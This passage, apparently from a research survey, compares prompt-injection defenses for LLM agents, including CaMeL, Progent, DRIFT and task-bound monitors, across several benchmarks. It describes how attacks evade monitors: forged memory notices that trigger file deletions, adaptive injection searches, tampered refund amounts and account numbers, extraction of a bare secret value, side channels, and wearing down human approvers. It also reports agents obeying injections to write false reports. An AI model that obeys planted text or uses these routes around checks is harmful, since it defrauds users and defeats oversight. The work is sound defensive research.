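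The CaMeL result is also weak evidence about CaMeL as its designers intended it, because Ji and colleagues disabled the manually configured parts that normally decide which labels each tool accepts. In another of their runs, the user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a notice from the landlord. The quarantined model returned the attacker's account number, and CaMeL scheduled the payment. A policy requiring a trusted recipient would have stopped it, as in the invoice case.

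In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which introduced their language for agents, Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with and without its policies. Some injections succeeded with the policies off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its utility collapsed.

In one successful injection, the planner undid its own isolation. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner hadn't seen the file, so it wrote a program with a branch for every available tool so that it could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. This gave the file's author the control over tool calls that CaMeL is designed to withhold, and only a policy check could then have stopped a harmful call.

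### An automated search against Progent and CaMeL

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to test more recent out-of-band systems. The ten defenses they tested included Progent, CaMeL, DRIFT and ROPE. ROPE comes from their own research group and accepts a sensitive argument only if its value can be traced to the user.

The search starts with existing injections, ranked by how many test cases each one succeeds in. Gemini 3.1 Pro uses the ranking to predict what kind of defense is active, then writes a new injection, which is tested and added to the ranking. This cycle runs six times for each of the attacker's goals. The attacker doesn't know which defense is installed or what the user will ask, so a good injection has to work across several user requests.

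With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, the search raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT. The rate against DRIFT also more than doubled on the two other models in the main comparison. DRIFT uses an LLM to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task, and Ma and colleagues found that the search generally worked better against defenses with a learned component like this.

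The search succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent, compared with 5.1% for the best earlier automated attack given the same number of trials. Five defenses had nearly stopped the standard injection, and Progent was the only one of them against which the search did no better than that injection. Ma and colleagues rate CaMeL as the most effective defense overall, but it also lost the most utility on four of the five models they tested.

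They also sorted user tasks by how much the user leaves open. "Pay the bill in this file" names the action but leaves the amount and recipient to the file. "Do everything on my to-do list" leaves even the action open. Under the adaptive search, attacks on PIGuard succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified tasks and 54.2% of tasks with an open action. For Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate was at most 11% in every category.

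That resistance comes partly from restricting what the agent can do. When a request is open-ended, Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read data, so an injection can't get the agent to change anything. The same restriction would prevent the agent from doing most tasks on the to-do list.

The search is a demanding test for a detector but a limited one for a fixed check, because it keeps the attacker's goals the same and mostly changes how the injection presents them. An attacker who had read the policy might choose a different goal, try to corrupt a label, or aim the injection at the person who approves payments. An attacker who doesn't know which defense is in place can't plan these attacks.

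### A protocol for a stronger test

Narisetty and colleagues propose a standard evaluation for out-of-band defenses. Researchers would run Progent, CaMeL and other systems with available code on ASB and all 629 of AgentDojo's original cases. The attacker would know the policy and would use four methods:

- optimizing the injected text against the installed monitor
- forging provenance wherever an outsider can influence the labels
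- manipulating the person who endorses actions
- probing the monitor for side channels

The researchers would report how often attacks succeed, the system's utility compared with an undefended agent, how much time and computation the monitor uses, and how often the system asks for approval. Counting approval requests matters because a system could score well on security and utility by passing every difficult decision to a person.

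Narisetty and colleagues tested only one defense, on one benchmark, with one handwritten attack on the policy model, and left CaMeL and FORGE to future work. Shi, Ji, Ma and their colleagues cover more attacks and systems, but none of them tried to forge labels or deceive a real person into approving an action.

The protocol would be more informative if researchers also ran each adaptive attack on the undefended agent and recorded what stopped every failed attempt. Suppose an attack fails 97% of the time. If the agent proposed the harmful call and the fixed check blocked it each time, better wording wouldn't help the attacker. If the agent or the policy model ignored the injection, the success rate would probably rise with a better search. The protocol also doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker gets, although the results for in-band defenses depended heavily on that number.

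The four methods don't include attacks that stay entirely within the policy. Narisetty and colleagues plan to study those next.

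## Studies that test both families in one setting

Published attack success rates for Progent on AgentDojo range from 1.0% to 7.7%, and CaMeL's utility there ranges from 30% to 77%. The teams used different models, policies and attacks, and such differences confound any comparison between an in-band defense from one paper and an out-of-band defense from another. A few recent studies remove most of these differences by running both families on the same tasks, but their results conflict.

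### How much the setting matters

The software around the model has a large effect. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) collected attacks that had succeeded against a minimal agent that can only run shell commands, then replayed them with the same models and tasks in Claude Code and in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Only 102 of the 456 replays (22%) succeeded. Some of that drop may be due to selection, since an attack chosen because it worked once won't always work again.

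The scoring rule can matter just as much. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) put a forged cleanup notice into the memory of agents that also had a stored instruction to preserve one directory. Over 14,294 trials on 29 models, agents issued a delete command naming that directory in an average of 1.21% of trials. The rate rises to 12.9% if deleting the folder that contains the directory also counts, and to 20.2% if any delete command counts. Leong fixed the narrowest rule before collecting the data and added the rule that gives 12.9% in a corrected version of the paper from October 2026.

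The layout of the messages can reverse the ranking of two models. On one set of attack prompts, GPT-4.1 mini deleted files in 28.8% of trials when the conversation ended with a tool result and in 5.2% when it ended with a user message. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate rose from 19.2% to 54.8%. The two layouts also differed in wording and format, so the last message may not be the cause.

### Shell agents in INFUSE

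INFUSE is a benchmark of 40 computing tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, and 56 handwritten attacks planted in files, settings and terminal output. The agent works in an isolated container and runs one shell command per turn. GPT-4o mini then judges from the record of the run whether the injection compromised the agent. Separate deterministic checks look for evidence such as a changed credential.

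Progent and CaMeL are designed for structured tool calls, so Nguyen and colleagues had to adapt them to free-form shell commands. Their version of Progent breaks each command into parts and checks the parts against a list of permissions derived from the user's task. Their "CaMeL-style" gate also derives its policy from the user's request alone and controls where commands can send or write data. It has no interpreter or quarantined model, and the agent reads untrusted text directly. Both gates replace a blocked command with a harmless placeholder.

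The team tested each gate on 200 combinations of task and attack and ran the undefended agent on the same ones:

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, CaMeL-style gate | Attack success, Progent port | Utility under attack, no defense | Utility under attack, CaMeL-style gate | Utility under attack, Progent port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
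| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | – | – | – |

Neither gate measurably lowered attack success on any model. With 200 cases in each group, a real reduction of a few points could go unnoticed, but a reduction as large as the one Shi and colleagues reported for Progent on AgentDojo would have been visible. The only clear change was an increase in attack success with the Progent port on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

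The in-band defenses did better. The team compared the 8B and 70B versions of Meta-SecAlign with the Llama models they are built on, on 400 combinations. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8B model (a 55% reduction) and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70B model (a 74% reduction).

A carefully worded prompt also helped. Nguyen and colleagues put the user's request in brackets, told the model to follow nothing else and repeated the reminder after every command. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable on them, this reduced average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. Labeled delimiters reduced it to about 26%, and two guard models designed for chat safety reduced it only to about 44%. These averages are approximate because the team didn't run every defense on the same tasks. The prompt raised utility by 42.4 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by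 16.9 points with Gemma 3 12B.

### Why the gates may have scored so badly

By these figures, a reminder in the prompt protects an agent better than a deterministic check on its commands. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion about the gates to the versions they ported themselves. They don't test why those gates did so badly, but the experiment's design suggests several possible reasons.

The scoring may matter most. The judge is instructed to count a run as compromised if the agent adopts the injected goal, even partially. The matching instructions for human annotators state that an unsuccessful attempt counts. If an agent tries to add an attacker's login key and the gate blocks the command, the run probably still counts as a successful attack. Meta-SecAlign gets full credit when the model ignores the same injection. The deterministic checks would be a fairer test of a gate, but the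 paper gives only the judge's scores for these comparisons.

The judge also makes mistakes. People labeled a sample of runs, and the judge missed 24 of the 60 in which they thought the agent had complied with the injection. Such errors add noise to both families' scores, whereas counting blocked attempts makes only the gates look worse.

Shell commands are also hard to write a policy for, because a single command can do almost anything. The 20 attacks used to test the gates include lowering a version number in a project file, making every file in the project writable by anyone and disabling a check that runs before code is saved. An agent editing a project needs permission to change its files, so a rule about commands and destinations could easily allow many of these attacks. None of the 20 steals data, the kind of harm CaMeL's data-flow rules are best suited to stop.

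Unlike CaMeL's planner, the agent behind the CaMeL-style gate reads the injection and can propose the attacker's command, so only the policy can block that command. The result is weak evidence about CaMeL itself but a useful warning to anyone who wants CaMeL's protection without rebuilding the agent.

With GPT-4o mini, the Progent port cut utility by about two-thirds but attack success by only 3.5 points. This may be because an ordinary task can require a dozen commands, while an attack can require only one. If a gate blocks 10% of commands at random, a 12-command task has a 0.9¹², or 28%, chance of avoiding a block, while a one-command attack has a 90% chance.

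None of this fully explains why attack success with Claude Sonnet 4.6 quadrupled. An agent whose commands keep failing may look for another route and so read more of the planted text. The baseline may also be too low because a spending cap cut runs short, which is how Nguyen and colleagues explain the model's low attack success rate in the full benchmark. Utility data for this model would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but they didn't record any.

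### Proposed and executed attacks

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, recorded what the model proposed separately from what the tools carried out. Their simulated environment has 13 tasks and 12 tools, including some that send mail, change settings and adjust industrial equipment. A program that plays no part in any defense compares each executed action with what the user's request authorized.

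They built four monitors:

- A tool allowlist permits any call to a tool on the list.
- Simple argument checks also look at recipients, file paths and other values.
- Hardened checks are meant to see through common ways of disguising those values.
- A task-bound monitor permits only the specific actions that the user's task requires, and restricts what the agent can send out after it reads confidential data.

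The in-band defenses were a warning in the prompt, spotlighting and a detector, which was the agent's own model with a prompt to classify text. The team ran each defense against fixed attacks on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacked runs per model:

| Defense | Proposed, 1.5B | Executed, 1.5B | Proposed, 7B | Executed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
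| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool allowlist | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Task-bound monitor, spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

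In the study by Aljumaily and colleagues, the models proposed the attacker's action about as often with the task-bound monitor as without it, but the share of attacks that took effect fell from 66% to 1.3% on the smaller model and from 86% to 7.7% on the larger one. Counting only proposals would have missed this benefit. For the in-band defenses, the counts of proposed attacks and attacks that took effect are nearly the same. This difference makes it more plausible that INFUSE's scoring hid some of the gates' benefit, although it can't show how much.

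On the larger model, no attack succeeded in 156 runs with spotlighting and the detector, while 12 succeeded with the task-bound monitor. If the two defenses were equally effective, all 12 successes would occur with the monitor in fewer than one in 4,000 experiments.

All 12 of the 7B model's failures behind the monitor came from a single task, as did the smaller model's two. In that task, the agent writes a status report and the injection tells it to include a false statement about pressure. Each task had 12 attacked runs, so the 7B model must have written the false report every time. The monitor lets the agent write the report and cannot judge whether it is true. A detector can catch this attack because it reads the planted instruction itself.

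The defenses also affected ordinary work, especially on the smaller 1.5B model. With no attack, it completed 50% of tasks without a defense, 37% with spotlighting and the detector, and 71% with the task-bound monitor. A monitor can raise utility because a weak model makes unauthorized calls even without an attacker. The 1.5B model did so in 40% of its ordinary runs, and the task-bound monitor blocked all of those calls. The 7B model completed almost every task under every defense. Each utility figure is based on 78 runs.

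Aljumaily and colleagues point out that the task-bound monitor's low rates are partly a result of the test's design, because the monitor enforces the same list of authorized actions that the scoring program uses. A developer rarely has such a complete and correct list. INFUSE tested its gates under harder conditions, with rough policies and an agent that could type any command.

### Twenty-seven, eighteen, six and one

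The team also tested the monitors without a model. Of 33 attack variants that would have done harm, the tool allowlist let through 27, the simple checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1. The variants used tricks familiar from web security, such as adding the attacker to a list of otherwise legitimate recipients or using a web address that starts with a trusted name but leads somewhere else.

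All four monitors are out-of-band and deterministic, but the weakest let through 82% of the variants and the strongest 3%. As with Faramesh, being outside the model didn't make a weak check effective. In the invoice case, a monitor that only checks that the plumber's account number appears somewhere in the recipient field might accept "55-0192, 88-7310".

The simple and hardened checks performed almost identically in the runs with real models, but those runs couldn't show the value of hardening because the fixed attacks didn't disguise their arguments. In a simulation where the attacker had up to 25 attempts and varied the arguments, attacks succeeded 84.6% of the time against the simple checks and 30.8% against the hardened ones. An attacker can therefore adapt to a monitor by changing the format of an argument rather than finding more persuasive wording.

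### A simulated 100%

Aljumaily and colleagues also report that a persistent adaptive attacker defeats every combination of in-band defenses 100% of the time. The test used a simulated model instead of a real one, with a formula setting the probability that it follows an injection. The formula assumes that in-band defenses weaken with each attempt, which almost guarantees that the attacker succeeds given enough attempts.

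The runs with real models support it only in part. Aljumaily and colleagues used them to estimate how often an attacker would succeed within ten independent attempts, using whichever type of fixed attack worked best against each defense:

| Defense | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 91% | 85% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 84% | 60% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 38% | 0% |
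| Task-bound monitor | 8% | 8% |

The detector's zero on the 7B model contradicts the simulation, as the paper acknowledges. But these attacks were fixed, so the searches by Nasr and colleagues are much better evidence of how detectors perform against an adaptive attacker.

Another part of the simulation doesn't depend on the assumption about weakening. It replaces the model with one that always obeys the attacker and tries every available trick, while the tools, monitors and scoring program are working code. Attacks got past the task-bound monitor on 3 of the 13 tasks, and none counted as severe. However, the severity scale rates attacks by the tool they use, regardless of content, so every false report scores 3 out of 10. That could be far too low in a plant where people act on pressure readings.

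The simulation also covers human approval, using simulated reviewers. Without a monitor, an attacker who kept submitting requests always got a severe action approved eventually. Even a reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests and never tires will miss at least one of 25 with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. When the software refused everything after the first request in a session, severe actions went through in 17.3% of simulated runs. Real reviewers may behave differently, but a cap on requests is easy to add and works against anyone who relies on wearing the reviewer down.

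### Forged memories and deleted files

Leong studied both families on one kind of harm, an agent deleting files because of text in its memory. Leong tested the prompt defenses and the external monitor in separate experiments with different messages, so their success rates can't be compared. Leong is the sole author and has not released the code or data.

Some prompt defenses worked very well on particular models. In one test, they cut GPT-4.1 mini's deletion rate from 100% to 1%, and the rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro to zero. Leong then had another LLM rewrite the attack repeatedly, without telling it how the defense was worded. Within 50 queries, this produced an attack that succeeded every time against the strongest single prompt defense on GPT-4.1 mini.

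The same kind of search never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries. This is encouraging, but the search used GPT-4.1 mini to write the attacks, and its only goal was file deletion. Attackers with more varied goals succeeded against the same model on nearly a third of tasks in the *BrowseSafe++* tests.

Models can also appear resistant because they react to particular words. GPT-5.5 never deleted files when a forged notice used headings such as "SYSTEM-ROOT", but it did so in 84% of trials when the memory described routine maintenance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four reworded attacks but deleted files in 69.3% of trials when the instruction was the third item on an ordinary task list.

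Leong's monitor works in two stages. Genuine memory records carry a code computed with a secret key, and before the model sees the text, software discards any record whose code is missing, wrong, expired or already used. If the model later asks to delete something, a second check requires a token that names the folder in which deletion is allowed. The model never sees the token and can't alter it.

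In 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent never removed a file outside the permitted folder. However, 750 of those trials ended at the first stage, before any model ran, so the total overstates the evidence. In the other 600, models tried 83 times to delete something outside the folder that a token covered, and the monitor refused every attempt. Leong describes this as a test that deterministic checks work correctly, not as an estimate of how well they would resist an adaptive attacker.

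The way the check was implemented mattered again. Thirty-four of the 83 attempts used a link that sat inside the permitted folder but pointed outside it. A simpler check that compares only the path's text would have approved all 34. Leong's monitor checks where the link leads.

The monitor allowed deletions inside the permitted folder. Leong simulated a trusted program that signs text written by an attacker, as a mail-importing tool might do with the plumber's doctored invoice. The agent deleted the files the attacker named in 31 of 42 trials, and in 36 of 42 when the trials were rerun with longer replies allowed. If the trials were split evenly between the three models, at least 8 of those 36 deletions came from Claude Sonnet 5, the model that had resisted 900 rewritten attacks. The signature confirmed which program had passed the text on, and both the model and the monitor treated the request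 as legitimate.

### An approved destination and a stolen secret

A developer who combines several controls can also leave a gap. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave a coding agent tasks such as uploading a status report to an approved service. The injected text included an instruction to send a secret to the same service. They ran 110 trials on a small set of tasks and 300 on a larger one, and judged success by what the server received.

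A sandbox with no network access stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in the small set and 12 of 24 in the larger one. To let legitimate uploads through, the researchers added a program outside the sandbox that sends any request a guard has approved. This restored the uploads but also let the theft succeed again, because the guard approved requests by destination without checking their contents.

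They then blocked any upload that contained a complete line from the secret file. All the ordinary tasks still worked, but two attacks got through by sending only the secret value. If the file contained `API_KEY=7f3a`, for example, sending `7f3a` alone would pass. In a later test, they accepted only the exact text of the expected report. This stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with slightly different formatting. A version that ignored those formatting differences accepted the reports and still stopped the attacks, though they tested it in only four runs.

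Singh and Srinivasa also combined a sandbox with a guard that uses an LLM as a judge. In the valid runs, the sandbox stopped the attacks that the guard missed. With the outside program added, both attacks that tried to send encoded secrets to the approved service did so. All of these experiments are small and use a single local model, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

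### Where the results agree and where they conflict

INFUSE and the experiments by Aljumaily and colleagues and by Leong all give reason to distrust any general success rate for in-band defenses. The same warning barely affected Qwen2.5-1.5B but cut successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B by about a third. Results vary as much between detectors as between models. The chat-safety guards in INFUSE were among the weakest defenses tested, while a Qwen model with a suitable prompt was the best detector in another of these studies. Differences in the attacks could account for some of that gap.

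The experiments also consistently show that a monitor's protection is limited by its policy. Monitors that followed their rules correctly still allowed a report that looked true and a deletion in the right folder. INFUSE's attacks on project files are probably another example, but this is a guess without logs of what each gate blocked.

The studies' results conflict on which family stops more attacks. In INFUSE, Meta-SecAlign and the hardened prompt did much better than the gates. In Aljumaily and colleagues' runs, the task-bound monitor did better than any in-band defense on the smaller model but worse than the detector on the larger one. Leong's design can't resolve the conflict. The conflict is smaller than it appears if INFUSE counted blocked attempts as successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues could find out without running new attacks, by applying their deterministic checks to the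 final state of the defended runs.

Testing both families against an adaptive attack would be more informative, but none of these studies does so under matched conditions. Meta-SecAlign's 7.8% in INFUSE was measured against fixed text, and the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues nearly always got past the same defense. The gates might also do worse against an attacker who had read their rules and could write any shell command.

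## Attacks that stay within the policy

An attacker who has read a monitor's rules may not need to break any of them. Leong's monitor worked correctly but still allowed agents to delete the files an attacker had named, because those files were in the permitted folder. Attacks like this change the details of a task the user wants done. Most have remedies, but each remedy makes the agent less useful, takes up the user's time or requires a lot of setup.

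### A changed account number

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay Marsh Plumbing's latest invoice to the account printed on it. This time the attacker changes only the account number, from 55-0192 to 88-7310. A detector finds no instruction to flag, and CaMeL makes the payment if its policy accepts account numbers from a sender the user has named.

The operator has three options:

- Block payments to any account that isn't on a list of known payees. This stops the theft, along with every first payment to an honest new plumber.
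- Ask the user to confirm the account. This helps only if the user checks the number against something other than the email.
- Accept the risk and pay.

The choice between asking and accepting depends on how common fraud is. Let p be the share of new account numbers that are fraudulent, L the loss from one fraudulent payment, d the share of frauds the user catches when asked, and c the cost of the user's time. Asking is worthwhile when

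p · d · L > c.

For a 480-dollar invoice, a check that costs 5 dollars and catches 90% of frauds pays for itself once more than 1.2% of new account numbers are fraudulent. If the user catches only 20% of frauds, the threshold rises to about 5%. Attackers can also adapt, so an operator who skips the check for small payments will probably receive more small fraudulent invoices.

### Tampering with a refund

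Most prompt-injection benchmarks give the attacker a separate task, such as making a second transfer. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested task tampering, their term for attacks that change the outcome of the user's own task. The team, mostly at Amazon, built 90 cases in three simulated settings: a company's office tools, a software project and an online marketplace.

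In one case, the agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user tells it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer's evidence, which the agent also has to read, gives reasons for paying $1,074.99. The user wants the agent to issue a refund, so the attack changes only the amount.

The benchmark defines planted content as prompt injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, even if it contains no instruction. A false statement from a source that does have that authority is misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect. The altered invoice is misinformation, because a plumber's email is the natural source for the plumber's account number. It would fit the benchmark only if the user had named another source for the number, such as the company's supplier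 records. The benchmark's cases are therefore easier than the invoice case, because the agent can always look up the right answer.

For each case, the team kept the harmful outcome the same and varied the false statement meant to produce it. They wrote 1,343 attacks of six kinds, plus 90 that combined several kinds. The table shows average success rates across five models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5). The last column gives the rates for an agent protected by DRIFT's isolator, an LLM that looks for injected text in tool results and removes it.

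| What the planted text misstates | Example in the refund case | Success, no defense | Success, DRIFT isolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Issue a refund of 1,074.99 dollars | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule | Policy adds a 175-dollar repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
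| The meaning of a record | The 899.99 dollars shown excludes repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | The authorized refund is 1,074.99 dollars | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Attacks on the goal most resemble the instructions in older benchmarks. With no defense, only false rules clearly outperformed attacks on the goal, by 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.4). The isolator made the differences between attack types much larger. On the two models the team examined in detail, it completely removed 78% to 85% of attacks on the goal, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated facts or the meaning of a record. In one dispute over a used camera, a seller's bare order to deny the refund worked on none of the five undefended models, while an invented report from a Canon service center worked on three.

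### Seven defenses against task tampering

The team adapted seven defenses to the same agent. One of them, ARGUS, blocks any action that changes something unless the user's request or apparently normal content supports it. For CaMeL, the team wrote policies requiring important arguments, such as amounts and recipients, to come from trusted fields.

| Defense | Attack success | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | Successful attacks per 100 completed tasks |
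|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% | 20 |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% | 18 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% | 12 |
| DRIFT, isolator only | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% | 7 |
| DRIFT, full version | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% | 8 |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% | 24 |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% | 9 |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% | 14 |

The last column divides the number of successful attacks by the number of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task. CaMeL had by far the lowest attack success rate, but its agent completed only about one task in seven. It let through about as many attacks per completed task as DRIFT. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the tasks CaMeL can complete may be easier or harder to attack than the rest.

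Progent's overall effect on attack success was too small to distinguish from zero. On the two models with detailed logs, agents proposed 116 tampered calls and Progent blocked 8. The calls used tools that the task required, and the right arguments often became known only during the run. Progent did lower attack success in the office environment, from 14.8% to 6.4%, but utility there fell from 92.1% to 43.6%. DRIFT's full version adds checks against a plan, but these checks reduced utility without stopping more attacks.

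These results favor an in-band defense, although the attacks weren't adapted to any of the seven defenses. The team did rewrite the attacks to avoid a separate detector, and false facts remained among the hardest for DRIFT to catch. The team also tested its own versions of the defenses and ran each one only once per attack.

Zhang and colleagues propose that a monitor accept each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. In the refund case, the amount could come only from the order record. Someone would have to specify the authorized source for every argument, and the three environments have 91 tool actions in total. CaMeL's policies in this test were already a simple version of the idea. Its utility was very low, though that may be partly because it plans before reading any data.

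A simpler version puts the ranking of sources in the prompt. Prompts that named the authoritative sources in each environment cut attack success to 8.9% and left utility at 99.3%. But they also included the principle behind every test case, so Zhang and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in other settings. Neither version helps with the altered invoice, because the user chose the email as the source.

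### Reruns of CaMeL and the attacks that remained

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks to compare it with Randori, the agent they wrote in LLMbda. They repeated each of the 16 user tasks three times without an attack and tried to do the same for all 144 combinations of task and attack, but some of the attacked CaMeL runs didn't finish.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack, of 48 | Successful attacks |
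|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL completed nearly 50% fewer tasks with its policies on, and the policies prevented at most five attacks. All five successful attacks occurred in runs without the policies, but if the policies made no difference, this would still happen about one time in 28, so even this benefit is uncertain. However, the test probably understates the policies' value. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack requires a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so planning in advance is usually enough to stop it. Only the other 47 test the policies, and AgentDojo's standard injections are much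 less subtle than a changed account number.

Garby and colleagues argue that the few attacks that remain reveal a limit of information-flow control, since four independent systems fail on the same cases. But this claim combines two different cases, neither of which defeated all four systems. The first, a payment that follows the instructions in a text file, defeated Randori and CaMeL. The second, a hotel review that the agent quotes to its user, caused one failure each in CaMeL and FIDES and the only failure in TACIT, which controls agents through the type checker of the Scala programming language. All four systems also ran on AgentDojo, so they could fail only on the cases it contains.

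The payment case is a limit of label-based rules, because the labels are accurate and any such rule that stopped the attack would also block a legitimate file.

The hotel case is mostly an artifact of scoring. AgentDojo checks for certain text in the agent's output, so an agent that quotes the planted review word for word counts as compromised, even if it presents the text as one guest's opinion. A better scoring function would not count this as a failure. But an agent could also repeat the review as its own recommendation, which might well mislead the user.

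### Tasks that follow a document

Many ordinary requests make an agent's actions depend on text that someone else wrote. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and, if it is a meeting request, adding the meeting to the calendar. They call such tasks the deepest open problem for out-of-band defenses, because nobody has worked out in general which of these tasks can be made secure.

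For these tasks, CaMeL and RTBAS ask the user to endorse the action. An attacker can then try to deceive the user, and people who see many such requests stop reading them.

Randori avoids the prompts by having its planner write endorsements into the plan before the agent reads outside data, so planted text can't make the agent request one. But the planner has to decide whether to trust a file without seeing it, and if it trusts the file, the file's author controls the payment. With endorsement turned off, the agent can't complete the three banking tasks that require it to act on a file's contents.

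A developer can limit the damage by endorsing only a choice from a fixed list. In an example by Garby and colleagues, an isolated model sorts an incoming email into one of a few categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. With n possible categories, the attacker controls at most log₂ n bits. If the assistant could only choose among 16 known payees, an attacker who doctored an invoice would control at most 4 bits. The attacker could send the plumber's money to the wrong supplier, but not to an account they had just opened.

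This doesn't work for new payees, or when one of the listed options is itself what the attacker wants, such as denying a refund.

### Misleading text

CaMeL's scope explicitly excludes attacks whose only result is misleading text. Such text can still do harm, like the false pressure report that got past the task-bound monitor in Aljumaily and colleagues' experiment.

In 38 of the 90 task-tampering cases, the harm is in text the agent writes, such as an email or a note on a dispute. Without a defense, these attacks succeeded 19.2% of the time, compared with 15.5% for attacks on amounts, recipients and other fixed values. The difference is within the margin of error. A monitor can still intervene in these cases because the agent sends or saves the text through a tool. The benchmark doesn't score the answer that the agent shows its user, which may not pass through a monitor.

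DRIFT's isolator reduced the success rate of these text attacks to 6.7%. It works before the agent reads the planted text, so in principle it could also protect an answer on the screen. But it is an in-band defense, so it is weak against adaptive attacks. The isolator also removed legitimate content in about 4% to 5% of runs.

CaMeL held the success rate of text attacks to 1.9%, but its utility was as low as before. An agent could instead attribute each claim to its source and let the reader judge, but the reader would then have to do some of the checking that the agent was supposed to do for them.

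### Wrong labels

A monitor that relies on provenance labels can also enforce its policy correctly on mislabeled data. Labeling is difficult partly because developers must decide how much data one label should cover. In the benchmark's camera dispute, a single record contains the contested amount, the buyer's claim and the seller's response. Labeling the whole record untrusted prevents the agent from relying on the amount, but labeling it trusted lets both parties write trusted text. Zhang and colleagues therefore labeled each field of each tool result separately in their CaMeL test.

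Even labels on individual fields may be too simple, because whether a source can be trusted depends on the subject. In the benchmark's office environment, an outside vendor is a reliable source about itself but not about its competitors. A label limited to "trusted" or "untrusted" can't capture this difference, and a more detailed one takes more work to assign and maintain.

Software can also lose a correct label. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program has inserted it into a longer piece of text. Their verified interpreter rules out errors of this kind, though it can't correct a label that was wrong from the start. It also requires the model to write its programs in LLMbda, an unfamiliar language with no built-in error handling. Randori still completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, so this requirement may reduce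 task completion only modestly.

When data has no label, the safe default is to treat it as untrusted. This prevents a forgotten label from giving an attacker authority, but it also blocks legitimate work until someone notices and adds the label.

### Leaks through errors and refusals

Labels track data as it moves through a program, but an outsider can also learn something from whether an event happened. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such side channels in their own system. In one, a harmless-looking result depends indirectly on private data, and in the other, private data determines whether an error occurs. The designers also discussed timing leaks, which their implementation reduces.

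CaMeL censors the messages that its planner receives to limit leaks through errors, but without a formal guarantee. In Randori, the agent instead rehearses its program on artificial data, correcting it until it works, and only then runs it on the real data. Errors during rehearsal therefore can't reveal anything private. But rehearsal doesn't check for information-flow violations, so a program can pass and still be blocked in the real run.

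A refusal by the monitor can leak information too. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to read a protected salary record under an attacker's influence. The monitor refuses and no data comes back, but the agent can now infer that the record exists. If it mentions this in a later message to an outsider, ordinary data tracking finds no connection between that message and the record.

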